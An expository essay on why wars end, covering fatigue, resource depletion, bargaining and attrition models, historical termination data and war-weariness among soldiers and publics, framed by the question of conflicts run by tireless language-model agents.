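# How fatigue and exhaustion end human conflicts, and what could replace them for tireless agents

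## What does it mean for a conflict to end through exhaustion?

War termination is the process by which fighting stops, whether because one side wins, the sides reach an agreement, or the fighting lapses. The term also refers to the study of this process. A familiar explanation is that people stop fighting partly because they tire. Soldiers become reluctant to attack, families grow tired of losses and shortages, governments run short of money, and leaders who had ruled out compromise start asking what terms they could get. Long strikes and lawsuits often end similarly.

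A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses messages and actions towards a goal over many steps. Because it does not tire, it can repeat a demand for the thousandth time as readily as the first. If fatigue is a major reason human conflicts end, then conflicts that people hand over to such agents may lack one of the usual ways of ending. How much this matters depends on what fatigue does in human conflicts, and the usual word for it, "exhaustion", covers several different things.

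### Fatigue, depletion and political cost

In the broad sense, exhaustion means running out of what a party needs to continue: people, weapons, money or political support. A writer in Small Wars Journal (2025) describes such an ending to the war in Ukraine and calls it burnout, an outcome distinct from clear victory and from political compromise, with frozen front lines and no settled sovereignty. In the writer's view, a decline in Western aid would speed up the burnout. But aid is mostly money and weapons, while the word "burnout" describes tired people. An army can still have shells when its soldiers have lost the will to fire them, or the reverse.

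Fatigue, in the strict sense, is a decline in a person's willingness or ability to continue that comes from having continued for a long time. In a society at war it is called war-weariness, and it shows in opinion, protest, desertion or votes. Depletion is the running down of stocks such as soldiers, ammunition and credit. Domestic political damage is the harm that continuing does to leaders, who may lose an election or the support of their generals. Attrition, the gradual wearing down of the other side's resources or will, can work through any of these, which is probably one reason writers on war seldom distinguish them.

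Some studies of how wars end partly separate fatigue from material depletion and domestic political pressure. *How wars end* (Sweijs and Bertolini, 2022), a paper for a Dutch research centre, lists five influences on whether a war stops: the prospect of victory, the human, economic and military costs, outside pressure, pressure on leaders at home, and each side's reasons to trust a settlement. Fatigue has no separate entry, but it is part of an idea the paper takes from Clausewitz, the "culminating point" at which an attacker can no longer keep advancing because of supply problems, the need for rest or the strength of the opposition. This definition includes both depletion and fatigue. *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate?*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats war-weariness and domestic politics as distinct factors, and claims that ending any war requires a change in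 the governing coalition.

Now put a program in the place of the negotiator or the commander. The person, firm or state for which an agent acts, and which bears the costs, is the agent's principal. A tireless agent is one whose willingness to continue does not fall merely because time has passed, though its resources may run out. This is a narrow definition. A tireless agent can still change course when it receives new information or new instructions, or when it reaches a spending limit. It lacks only the drift towards giving in that comes from duration alone. (Whether real language-model agents fit the definition is an empirical matter.)

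The agent itself does not tire, but the other forms of exhaustion still apply. It can still deplete resources. An agent in a commercial dispute uses up computing time and its principal's money, and one that directs drones uses up drones. A long conflict can also erode political support for the principal, especially if the principal is a government that answers to voters. The principal can also tire of the conflict and call the agent off.

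The link between the two is doubtful. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, mentions an old argument that wars happen because leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He leaves it out of his own theory but considers it very important in practice. An agent with authority to refuse terms is in a similar position to those leaders, unless its goal accounts for its principal's losses.

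### Why costly wars are a puzzle

Both sides in a war can usually foresee its losses, so mounting losses alone don't explain why it ends. If the two sides expect two years of fighting to lead to a settlement, they could agree on something like that settlement today and keep what the fighting would destroy. Fearon calls this the central puzzle about war, and Baliga and Sjostrom still start from it in their survey of the field.

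In his model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, but both suffer losses. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6, and the losses from fighting would equal 0.10 of the prize for A and 0.15 for B. War is then worth 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 to A, and 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. A prefers any share above 0.50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 0.25, which leaves A with less than 0.75. Any division that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 is therefore better than war for both.

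That interval is the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting on. If A's chance of winning is p and the two sides' losses from fighting are a and b, the range runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is a + b, so smaller losses make the range narrower. These losses are measured relative to the stakes, so the same number of deaths counts for more in a quarrel over a minor border post than in a war of survival.

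Fearon needs only three mild assumptions for this result. First, there must be some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it exactly. Second, neither side may like risk so much that it would rather gamble for everything than take an even split. Third, the prize must be divisible. People most often doubt this last assumption, since some prizes, such as a throne, can't be shared. Fearon replies that states can add side payments, link one issue to another, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. He thinks that when states refuse these options, the reason usually lies in domestic politics rather than in the prize itself. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that the problem of indivisible stakes is actually a commitment problem.

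That leaves two main reasons why rational parties miss a deal that both would prefer.

Private information is what one side knows about its strength, costs or resolve and the other does not. Suppose the numbers above stay the same, except that B has weapons A has not seen and therefore believes its own chance of winning is 0.7, not 0.4. B now values war at 0.55 and A still values it at 0.50. Together they want 1.05 of a prize worth 1, so there is no bargaining range. (If B put its chance at 0.6, a narrow range would remain, with A's share between 0.50 and 0.55.) Neither side can trust what the other says about its strength or resolve, because both know that each gains from exaggerating. If A would settle for 0.51, for example, it does better when B believes that it will hold out for 0.70.

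Fearon lists a population's willingness to keep up a long war among the things that leaders may know better than their opponents. Sides therefore hide their own fatigue and misjudge their opponent's. Replacing the soldiers or the diplomats with software does not remove this problem, since the patience of the principal behind the software is still hard to observe from outside.

In a commitment problem, both sides want a deal, but it fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 this year to 0.9 next year, and both sides know it. Fighting is worth 0.25 to B this year (0.40 − 0.15) but less than nothing next year (0.10 − 0.15), so A could then break any agreement and demand nearly everything. Unless A can hand over enough in advance to make up for what B stands to lose later, B has a reason to attack now, even if both sides are honest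 about the facts.

### What fighting has to change

These explanations of why wars start also bear on why they stop. *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War* (Reiter, 2003) describes the approach as treating a war's beginning, conduct and end as a single bargaining process. Whatever kept the parties from a deal before the war should have weakened by the time it ends.

When private information prevents a settlement, battles and wartime talks reveal who is strong and who was bluffing, expectations converge, and a bargaining range opens up. This process doesn't require fatigue, so a tireless agent that updates on evidence could go through it too. But Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, doubt that it can explain very long wars, because enemies in near-constant contact seem unlikely to need many years to learn enough about each other.

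They leave private information out of their own model to examine how fighting could solve a commitment problem. Two players hold finite stocks of resources and dispute a prize. In each round they can divide everything between them, and then each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to attack. A battle destroys part of both stocks and may cause one side to collapse. A player who attacks while the other does not cannot be the one that collapses, so there is always a temptation to break the peace. While there is still a lot to seize, that temptation outweighs any threatened retaliation, and they fight. Each battle leaves less to seize, which reduces the gain from a surprise attack.

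Under Leventoğlu and Slantchev's condition for certain war, if each battle has, for example, a 50 per cent chance of causing a collapse, peace is impossible as long as the prize and the stocks together would cover five or more further battles. At four, peace becomes possible, provided that each player threatens to fight to the finish if the other cheats. Leventoğlu and Slantchev then object that this threat is not fully believable, because if peace failed, both players would rather renegotiate than ruin each other. If players can make only believable threats, the fighting can last even longer. By the time they settle, each may have lost more than the prize was worth.

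The players in this model never tire. They are fully informed and consistent from the first round to the last, and they settle near exhaustion because their stocks are low. The model depends heavily on the advantage it gives to surprise, but it separates depletion from fatigue more cleanly than most histories can. It suggests that agents without fatigue could reach peace by depleting their resources, though this would be wasteful. The same issue arises in the war of attrition, a simpler contest without battles in which each side takes losses for as long as it stays in, and the one that stays longer takes the prize.

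### How wars have ended

Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 and find that 67 of them, or 64 per cent, ended short of total victory. They define a total victory as a war in which one side could no longer continue the military contest. In the other 67, both sides agreed to stop while they were still physically able to fight. Complete depletion can therefore explain at most 37 of the 104 endings, and fewer if some of the losers collapsed under a sudden blow instead of running out of the means to fight. The parties to the other 67 wars may have stopped because of fatigue or political damage. They could equally have stopped because of what they had learned about each other or because they expected further depletion.

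Most counts of how conflicts have ended since 1946 draw on the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's Conflict Termination Dataset (current version 4-2024). The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz 2021) defines an armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which force between two parties, at least one of them a state's government, kills at least 25 people in battle in a calendar year. An episode of conflict ends when an active year is followed by a year below that threshold. Each ending gets one of six codes: peace agreement, ceasefire, victory for one side, victory for the other, low activity, or the disappearance of one of the parties. There is no code for exhaustion. The codebook gives no totals, so the published figures are other people's tallies of the data, and they differ slightly.

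The longest-running tally of interstate conflicts comes from the newsletter Abroad Review. It lists 52 conflicts between 1946 and 2023, with 72 endings because some stopped more than once. Of these, 39 were military and 33 were diplomatic, meaning a ceasefire or a peace agreement. Fighting resumed within ten years after a third of the military endings and 15 per cent of the diplomatic ones, 18 in all. In those cases, it resumed after an average of 6.4 years following diplomatic endings and 3.1 years following military ones.

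The military group includes conflicts that petered out as well as victories, so these figures don't establish that victories are short-lived. A war that stopped because both sides were worn out, with nothing signed, would fall in that group. The two percentages correspond to 13 relapses in the military group and 5 in the other, and the published totals don't show how many of the 13 followed a real victory.

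Sweijs and Bertolini, using an earlier release of the Uppsala data, separate the categories better. Of 63 interstate wars from 1946 to 2005, 21 per cent ended in victory, 30 per cent in a ceasefire and 16 per cent in a peace agreement, while 33 per cent had some other outcome. (This is more wars than in the longer period above, most likely because each episode counts separately.) CSIS puts victories at 30 per cent of interstate wars. Some of these conflicts would not count as wars under UCDP's own definition, which requires at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year.

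Civil wars end without victory or agreement even more often than wars between states. According to IDOS (2015), a German development institute, 35 per cent of 357 civil war endings between 1946 and 2012 were military victories, 12 per cent were peace agreements, and 41 per cent had no clear outcome. Researchers at Freie Universität Berlin report that victory was the most common ending until the late 1970s, but that most wars since then have subsided without a winner, a treaty or a ceasefire.

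Kreutz's account gives little support for relabelling this large residue as exhaustion, though it is where one would look for it. When fighting drops below 25 deaths, he writes, the cause may be successful operations by the other side, a turn to nonviolent methods, an attempt to explore talks, reorganisation, infighting among rebels, or some mixture. The dispute behind a conflict coded as low activity may not even be over. Abroad Review gives the example of Eritrea and Ethiopia, whose border conflict entered the data through one major battle in 2016 and left it in 2017, when nobody recorded a death.

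Many wars also end quickly, which limits what fatigue can explain. CSIS's *How Does It End?*, which also uses Uppsala data, reports that 26 per cent of interstate wars since 1946 end in less than 30 days and another 25 per cent within a year. Those in the shortest group last eight days on average, which may be enough to run down a small army's ammunition but is hardly enough to weary a population. Of the wars in this group, 44 per cent stop with a ceasefire or a peace agreement.

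## Why does a contest of endurance ever stop?

Fatigue might explain why a four-year war finally ends, though it can't explain why an eight-day war does. To see what fatigue adds, it helps to start with a contest between two sides that never tire, in which each side only uses up resources for as long as it stays in. Once we know how that contest ends, we can let the two sides tire.

### A contest without fatigue

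In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, the biologist Maynard Smith (1974) analysed a contest of endurance to explain why many animals settle disputes without touching each other. Two animals might display at each other over a territory until one leaves. The one that stays gets the territory, and both use up time and energy for as long as the display lasts.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each side, and each side loses 1 for every day it stays. If everyone plans to leave after 40 days, a contestant who stays for 41 wins every time. If everyone plans to leave after 60 days, each loses 60 for an even chance of winning 100 and would do better to leave at once. Any fixed number of days fails in one of these ways once everyone plans on it, so if the two sides behave alike, neither can be predictable.

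How unpredictable they have to be follows from a single day's decision. Staying one more day costs c. It pays off only if the rival quits on that day, which brings the prize V. If the rival quits with probability h, staying is worth hV on average. When hV is more than c a side should stay, and when it is less the side should leave. A side is willing to do either only if

h = c / V.

Here h is the rival's concession rate, the chance per unit of time that it gives in if it has not already done so. With V = 100 and c = 1, h is 1 per cent a day. Both sides face the same decision, so both quit at this rate. The chance that one of them quits is about 2 per cent a day, so the contest lasts 50 days on average and each side's expected cost is 50. Each also has an even chance of winning 100, so its expected net gain is zero.

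Maynard Smith gives the same result in terms of the total loss x that a contestant will accept before leaving. It follows the distribution (1/V)e^(−x/V), in which small losses are the most common but there is no upper limit. He remarks that rational beings would toss a coin instead and have the loser retreat immediately, which would be worth 50 to each of them on average.

Neither side in this contest gets tired. The running cost of staying, c, is the same on day 200 as on day 1, and past costs don't matter because they can't be recovered. The contest still ends, because staying always has a cost and never looks strictly better than leaving. Endurance contests can therefore end without fatigue, but they need a running cost, because neither side would have a reason to leave if c were zero.

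### What fatigue changes

If the daily cost instead rises with time, at 0.02t on day t, it is near zero at the start, 1 on day 50 and 2 on day 100. The argument about a single day's decision still holds, so the concession rate is now 0.02t/100. It rises steadily, reaching 1 per cent on day 50 and 2 per cent on day 100. The chance that the contest is still going after t days is e^(−0.0002t²), compared with e^(−0.02t) when the cost is constant.

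| | Constant cost: 1 a day | Rising cost: 0.02t on day t |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 35 days | 59 days |
| Average length | 50 days | 63 days |
| Still going after 50 days | 37% | 61% |
| Still going after 100 days | 14% | 14% |
| Still going after 200 days | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Expected cost to each side | 50 | 50 |

The typical contest is longer with fatigue than without it, but only because these particular numbers make the first 50 days cheap. The more general effect is at the other end. About one contest in 55 passes day 200 when the cost is constant, and about one in 3,000 when it rises. (Whether real wars become likelier to end the longer they last is a separate, statistical question.)

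When two sides tire equally and both foresee it, fatigue makes very long contests rarer but doesn't change the average loss. Each side in effect chooses how much loss to bear, and fatigue only changes how quickly the losses build up. If fatigue raised the loss on day t from 1 to 1 + 0.02t, the median length would fall from 35 days to 27, but each side would still expect to lose 50.

Strangely, when fatigue is unequal, the side that suffers more wins more often. Suppose A's daily loss from fatigue doubles to 2 while B's stays at 1. B must now have a 2 per cent chance of quitting each day to keep A indifferent between quitting and continuing. A's chance stays at 1 per cent because it depends on B's loss. B therefore gives in first two times out of three.

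Myerson (2021), in *Game Theory and the First World War*, finds the same result in a broader version of the game and considers the result implausible. In this version, a side that gives in still receives the share v that its rival has offered, while a side that wins receives its own demand w. If both discount the future at rate r, the concession rate that keeps a side indifferent is (c + v)r / (w − v). This has the same form as c/V, but the running cost now includes the peacetime benefits a side forgoes by fighting, and the prize is the lasting value of the gap between the two demands. Each side's expected losses again cancel its expected gains from winning. Myerson offers this as an explanation of how rational states could stay in the First World War until their losses exceeded what they had hoped to gain.

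Myerson traces the implausible result to the absence of battles. In the basic game, the only possible event is a player quitting, so all the uncertainty must come from the players' random choices. In a war, uncertainty also comes from battles that everyone can observe. Suppose each side has a 1.5 per cent chance each day of a victory so decisive that the other gives in. With a prize of 100, that chance is worth 1.5 a day, which is more than a daily cost of 1, so both sides keep fighting and neither quits at random. If A's cost then rises unexpectedly to 2, it exceeds the value of that chance, and he would expect A's war effort to collapse.

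When a conflict involves battles, the more tired side loses. Fatigue also has a threshold, with no visible effect until the burden of going on outweighs the value of a chance to win, and a large effect after that.

### Giving way at once

The random quitting described above is only one solution to the game. In another, A never leaves and B quits on the first day. B would only lose by staying even one day if it is certain that A will stay, and A loses nothing by planning to stay when it is certain that B will go. The reverse, with A quitting at once, is equally stable.

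Maynard Smith shows that almost any difference both contestants can see is enough to settle which of them gives way, even if it has no bearing on who would last longer. In one of his examples, Hans Kummer left a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes, then let in a second male that had been watching. The second male avoided a fight. When Kummer later reversed the two males' roles with another female, the male that came first again kept her, so the order of arrival settled both contests without either male having to outlast the other.

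Later work gives more reason to take these lopsided solutions seriously. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) find that when each contestant has private information, such as how hungry it is, there is generally a continuum of such solutions. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, let the payoffs during the fight vary randomly and give the two sides different payoffs for leaving. However small these changes are, random quitting is no longer a solution if the players base their choices only on the current state of the game. The rate of 1 per cent a day is therefore a benchmark and shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

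So a shared expectation about who will give way often decides such a contest. Myerson suggests that a lost battle can create one. Once people believe that one side's cause is hopeless, its enemy has strong reason to hold on, which makes the belief self-fulfilling.

This gives both sides a strong reason to hide any sign of tiring. Maynard Smith notes that if contestants could announce how long they meant to stay, the only sensible announcement would be that they will stay for ever. He predicts that animals should display at a constant intensity whatever their intentions. Observations he cites of Siamese fighting fish fit this fairly well, since the eventual winners and losers behaved much the same until close to the end.

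### Fighting as a way of learning

In the simplest endurance contest, both sides know everything from the start, so they learn nothing by continuing. In the rival account, wars stop because fighting corrects mistaken estimates of each side's chances, which opens Fearon's bargaining range, the set of settlements both sides prefer to fighting on.

The political scientist Harrison Wagner developed this idea in a 2000 article. He distinguishes a fight to the finish from the more limited wars that states usually wage, during which they keep bargaining. Wikisum's *Wagner*, a set of student notes on the article, quotes him comparing limited fighting to an experiment that lets states test competing hypotheses about how a fight to the finish would end.

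Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, adds that states also learn from each other's offers. In his model, two sides bargain over a stream of benefits. One side makes a proposal, and if the other refuses, they fight a battle over one of a fixed number of military objectives. The side that refused then makes a counter-offer. A side that gains all the objectives imposes its terms. When both know the odds of winning a battle, they agree on the first proposal and never fight, even though luck would partly decide each battle. They fight only when one of them doesn't know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or very strong.

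Figures in Slantchev's (2006) correction to *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* show how quickly a battle can change such a belief. One side thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its opponent is very strong, and that the opponent is otherwise moderately strong. That side would win 15 per cent of battles against a very strong opponent and 75 per cent against a moderately strong one. Its estimate of the chance that the opponent is very strong falls to about 2 per cent after one victory, or rises to about 27 per cent after one defeat.

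Offers can be more informative than battles. The uncertain side can propose terms that only a weaker opponent would accept. A refusal rules out a weaker opponent in one step, whereas battles only make a weaker opponent less likely. A weak opponent can bluff in negotiations for a while, but its bluff becomes less believable if it keeps losing battles.

The two sides settle when the remaining doubt is too small to justify another battle. Slantchev calls this the principle of convergence. The sides need to agree only on how likely the various outcomes are, not on who would eventually win, so a side can make peace without believing it is beaten. For similar reasons, a weak state can gain from starting a war it expects to lose in the long run, as long as its opponent overestimates it and offers good terms early.

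Patience makes these wars longer, because players who care a good deal about the future will wait for better terms. Slantchev's original proof contained an error about what a side should infer when it receives an acceptable offer. His correction keeps the substantive conclusions, but in the new version sufficiently patient opponents, whether moderately or very strong, make demands that they know the other side will refuse. The uncertain side can't tell from those demands which kind of opponent it faces, so it has to learn from battles and from how its opponent responds to the offers it makes.

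This is a convincing account of how information can end a war, but it does not easily explain how long wars have lasted. Tuck points out in *Theoretical Perspectives on the Ending of Wars* that Germany could no longer win the Second World War by mid-1944 but did not surrender until May 1945, and that the Korean War went on for three years although neither side had a chance of clear victory after the first twelve months.

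Tuck's explanation is that the course of a war is much harder to judge than a count of battles suggests. American forces won most of their engagements in Vietnam but lost the war. The decision to settle also depends on the future, which nobody can check. Before most coalition troops left Afghanistan in 2014, the Taliban had little incentive to settle because they expected their position to improve. Leaders who hope that something will turn up are occasionally right. In 1762, the Russian empress Elizabeth died and an admirer of Prussia took the throne, which transformed Frederick the Great's dismal prospects.

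Enemies try to learn how tired each other are, and this can delay peace. Myerson describes a situation in which only a government close to collapse would suggest a compromise. Its enemy would understand this and refuse anything short of what it could expect from outright victory, so governments that are not close to collapse would avoid suggesting one. Mastro and Siegel (2023) reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. When a state opens itself to talks, its enemy becomes more inclined to think that it lacks resilience, meaning the ability to keep going, which even a determined state may lack. The enemy may then escalate. War-weary leaders may therefore want peace before they dare to say so.

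### When failure looks like progress

Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman (2020), in *Rational Quagmires*, combine learning with attrition to explain wars that are both long and wasteful. In their model, a strong government fights weaker rebels and makes settlement offers between periods of fighting. It doesn't know how strong the rebels are, but it knows that fighting wears them down.

Krainin and colleagues show that a government that keeps failing to defeat rebels may become more optimistic. Suppose the rebels can hold out for any whole number of months from one to ten, all equally likely, and then collapse. At the beginning, the government expects to wait 5.5 months, and the chance of a collapse in the first month is 10 per cent. If the rebels are still holding out after five months, the expected wait is down to three months and the chance of a collapse in the next month is up to 20 per cent.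 The government then has a better reason to continue than when it started, even though it has made no visible progress.

This depends on the rebels having a limited stock that they can't replace. If they recruit as fast as they lose people, and the government is unsure how well they recruit, five months without a collapse should make the government more pessimistic. A government can easily mistake one kind of opponent for the other, because in both cases it sees rebels who are still fighting.

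Krainin and colleagues also find that, contrary to common advice on ending wars, either reducing the government's uncertainty or improving its ability to commit itself can make war more likely. A government may even do better, judged from the outset, by binding itself to continue a war that will later be wasteful, presumably because rebels who expect this are more willing to accept its offers. Krainin and colleagues think their analysis helps explain the American experience in Vietnam.

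In *Rational Quagmires*, attrition matters because the rebels weaken. Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace* combines the two accounts differently. Two sides wait each other out, as in Maynard Smith's contest, until rare news arrives from the battlefield. Either one side then gives in immediately, or the waiting begins again with new concession rates. On this view, a long war could consist of quiet stretches when endurance matters, interrupted by short moments when information matters.

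### How destruction can make peace possible

Learning doesn't help when both sides already know the facts but still can't trust each other. Fearon observes in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that a war caused purely by a commitment problem should end only when one side defeats the other or when something outside, such as a third party, makes agreements enforceable. Yet most interstate wars end in negotiated settlements. He names Leventoğlu and Slantchev's work as a possible exception to this reasoning, because the players in their model reach a settlement by fighting, without outside help.

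Their model depends on a surprise attack being safe for the attacker, even straight after the two players have agreed on a division. This can lead to total war, as reasoning backwards from the end shows. Suppose one player has the resources for exactly one more battle and the other has enough for several. The stronger player won't hand over more than the weaker could expect from fighting, plus what the battle would destroy. But if the stakes are high enough, the weaker player could take that share and gain still more by a surprise attack, so no division keeps the peace and they fight. One round earlier, both know that the next battle is certain. If the stakes and the chance of a collapse are large enough, this makes the current battle certain too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the players fight from the beginning until one of them collapses.

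A limited war is possible when the players could hold out for about the same time. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's example, each battle lowers each player's payoff by 1 and carries an 18 per cent chance that one of them collapses and the other takes everything.

Fighting destroys resources, which shrinks the gain from breaking an agreement. If two players hold 6 units each, and would make peace in the next round after fighting in this one, a surprise attack leaves 10 units in total. The attacker takes all 10 with probability 0.18 and otherwise settles for 5, so the attack is worth 0.18 × 10 + 0.82 × 5 = 5.9. That is less than the 6 the attacker already has, so peace holds. If both players hold 7, the same attack is worth 0.18 × 12 + 0.82 × 6 = 7.08, which is more than 7, and peace fails. The battle destroys 2 units in both cases, but the attacker can seize more in the second.

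When the players have 8 each, peace is possible again. An attack would bring both down to 7, where they can't make peace, so they would have to fight again. That extra battle reduces the value of attacking to 7.44. An agreement holds only if breaking it would lead to enough further fighting, and the richer the players are, the more fighting it takes to deter them.

In the full example, each player starts with 30 and the prize is worth 12, for a total of 72. If neither player collapses during twelve rounds of fighting, they make peace in round 13 with 48 left to divide. In round 12, a surprise attack is worth about 28 to a player whose equal share would be 25, because peace will be available in the next round and the attacker risks little by waiting for it. In round 13, the next opportunity for peace is seven battles away, so an attack is worth slightly less than the equal share of 24, and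 peace just holds. The prospect of an early peace makes the earlier agreements fail.

If the players missed this opportunity, the next ones would come in rounds 20, 24, 27 and 29. Opportunities become more frequent as stocks run down, which is why Leventoğlu and Slantchev say that wars tend to end when the parties are nearing exhaustion. Their players are not very close to exhaustion at the first opportunity, though, since each still has 18 of the original 30. Together they have destroyed 24 to fight over a prize of 12. Dividing the prize equally leaves each with 24, which is less than the 30 either could have kept by giving up the prize at the start. Starting with 35 each would have led to five more battles.

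The example also produces few settlements. With an 18 per cent chance of a collapse in each battle, only about 9 per cent of these wars reach round 13. In the rest, one player collapses first. Different numbers would give different proportions, but these fit poorly with the historical record, in which nearly two-thirds of interstate wars ended short of total victory. The model is more useful for showing that destruction can solve a commitment problem than for estimating how often it does.

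### The hurting stalemate

William Zartman's theory of when conflicts are "ripe" for settlement is closer to how mediators talk about fatigue. Its best-known element is the mutually hurting stalemate, in which, as Tuck describes it, both sides recognise that they are locked in a war whose continuation benefits neither. Leventoğlu and Slantchev agree with Zartman that peace is possible only at certain moments, but disagree with him about what creates them. In their model, neither side is ever in a stalemate, since each can always risk another battle and perhaps win. Peace becomes possible when both sides can credibly threaten to punish a breach.

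Zartman argues that pain can end a war only if the parties also see a way out, meaning that each believes a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one. Without that belief, suffering can prolong a war. Tuck gives the example of Field Marshal Hindenburg, who argued in 1918 that Germany would be no worse off fighting on and losing than accepting all its enemies' demands. Tuck also notes that a society that has lost a great deal may demand more in a settlement, because it expects the terms to justify its losses.

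Critics object that a moment is judged ripe or unripe only by whether talks later succeed, so no case could count against the theory. Zartman replies that ripeness is defined by what the parties perceive, not by whether talks succeed. Researchers can look for it before talks begin, for example in leaders' statements that they cannot win or can no longer endure the war, and in objective signs such as casualties and a static front. He also treats ripeness as necessary but not sufficient for talks, since leaders can let a ripe moment pass.

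This answers the charge of circularity, but the idea is still hard to apply in practice because leaders have good reason to conceal the perceptions that would show a conflict to be ripe.

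## How does war-weariness reach the people who can stop a war?

In Zartman's theory, a conflict is ripe when the parties perceive that it is. In practice, the perceptions of the few people who can order the fighting to stop matter most. They seldom do the fighting themselves, so other people's suffering has to reach them indirectly. Soldiers may refuse orders, citizens may withdraw their support, supplies and allies may fail, or advisers may persuade a leader that the war is hopeless. Any of these channels can fail before it influences the leaders.

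### When soldiers refuse

The United States entered the Second World War expecting to screen out men who would break down. It turned away 1,681,000 of them for emotional, mental or educational reasons, according to a history of combat stress on GulfLINK, a US Defense Department website. The forces still recorded about one psychological casualty for every four wounded, and army psychiatrists estimated that medical staff treated four times that number near the front without recording them. The army adopted "Every Man Has His Breaking Point" as an official slogan during the war.

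Estimates of where that point lies vary widely. American Heritage's *fighting fear* puts it at 88 days of combat for the average soldier in North Africa. Schultz, a military history writer, says 200 to 240 days was typical, but that in the worst of the Normandy fighting 98 per cent of the men still alive after 60 days became psychiatric casualties. The National WWII Museum's *WWII Post-Traumatic Stress* reports that effectiveness in Normandy fell sharply after 30 days.

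Casualties among a soldier's companions may predict exhaustion better than days in combat. *A Life Events Scale for Armed Forces personnel* cites a study of 2,630 soldiers who broke down in Normandy, which estimated that even previously normal men became exhausted once about 65 per cent of their companions had become casualties. This fits what the psychiatrist Herbert Spiegel saw in Tunisia, where men seemed to keep going more out of regard for their comrades and trust in their officers than from hatred of the enemy. In comparable fighting, psychological casualties ranged from 3 per cent in some American units to 54 per cent in others. Rest also mattered. British riflemen lasted about 400 days, which Schultz attributes to the four days' relief they got every 12 to 14 days, while American troops sometimes stayed in battle for 80 days at a stretch.

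Armies have long been able to postpone fatigue, and they replace men who break down. A commander can ignore a good deal of exhaustion as long as his men break down one at a time.

War-weariness surfaced suddenly in the French army in 1917. General Nivelle's offensive along the Chemin des Dames that April left about 147,000 men killed, wounded or missing in two weeks, for small gains. Groups of soldiers then began refusing to take up positions in the front line. Leonard V. Smith, in *Chemin des Dames/Mutinies*, puts the number of mutineers at 25,000 to 30,000, with incidents in nearly half of all French divisions, though he thinks any total is misleading because men joined and left over several weeks. The commanders lacked the means to put the mutinies down by force.

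The soldiers' demands ranged from better food and more leave to an end to "injustice". Above all they wanted peace, but when pressed they did not want it on any terms, and they went back to duty by their own choice. Punishment came afterwards. Courts martial tried 3,427 men and passed 554 death sentences, and firing squads shot 49. (1914-1918-online's *military justice* gives the same figures, while The Independent has 75 executions out of 629 sentences.)

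Smith doesn't think this offensive was any more disastrous than the ones before it. In his view, the pattern of heavy casualties and falling expectations had become unacceptable. The mutinies did change French strategy. Under Pétain, Nivelle's successor, the army stayed mostly on the defensive until the summer of 1918, and the British took over the attacking. But France stayed in the war despite a refusal on this scale, and finished on the winning side. Having an ally that could carry on in the meantime must have helped.

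### Casualties and public support

The best-known evidence on tired citizens comes from American opinion polls. The political scientist John Mueller (1971), in *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam*, compared answers to the question of whether entering each war had been a mistake with the number of Americans killed, wounded or missing by the date of the poll. Support fell with the logarithm of casualties, in a strikingly similar way in both wars. For Korea, using the question that pollsters asked in almost identical words in both wars, his equation is

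support (%) = 117.44 − 15.51 × log₁₀(casualties so far).

The logarithm rises by 1 each time casualties multiply by ten, so each tenfold increase costs about 15.5 points of support.

| Casualties so far | Predicted support |
|---|---|
| 100 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 40% |

Early losses therefore move opinion far more than later ones. Going from 1,000 casualties to 10,000 costs 15.5 points. The next 9,000 cost about 4, and a further 9,000 on top of 100,000 cost about half a point. (The equation is only a fit to the range Mueller observed. Below about 13 casualties it predicts support above 100 per cent.)

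In a later passage that Econlib quotes, Mueller explains the curve by saying that reluctant supporters leave first and the decline slows as it reaches the more committed ones. This is a little different from everyone gradually tiring, because it would produce the same curve even if no individual's patience declined, as long as people started with different limits.

Mueller also noticed that Iraq did not fit this pattern. By early 2005, after about 1,500 combat deaths, as many Americans considered the war a mistake as had considered Vietnam one at the time of the Tet offensive in early 1968, when nearly 20,000 had died. At the rate support fell as casualties rose in Korea, a thirteenfold difference in losses corresponds to about 17 points, so support for the Iraq war was as low as if it had started 17 points lower. Mueller attributes differences like this to the stakes. In *Public Opinion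 as a Constraint on U.S. Foreign Policy* (2000), he estimates from polls that the public might have accepted 1,000 to 2,000 battle deaths to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, far fewer than it accepted in Korea or Vietnam.

### Deaths or the prospect of losing?

Casualties only ever accumulate, so they will track anything else that changes steadily during a war, including the public's view of whether it is being won. The blogger Bruce Miller (2007), in *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"*, raises this objection and adds that the Second World War doesn't fit the curve. That war cost far more American lives than Korea or Vietnam, yet in early 1944 only 14 per cent of Americans expected to look back on entering it as a mistake. (Most of the deaths came after that poll, though, which weakens the comparison.)

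Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler developed the objection into a rival theory in *Success Matters*, an article on the Iraq war. They tracked President Bush's approval rating against American deaths in three phases: the invasion, the occupation up to the handover of sovereignty in June 2004, and the months after. Deaths reduced his approval only during the occupation, when success looked most doubtful. They also ran surveys asking how many deaths people would tolerate. The answers depended both on whether people thought the war was right and on whether they thought it would succeed, but expected success mattered more.

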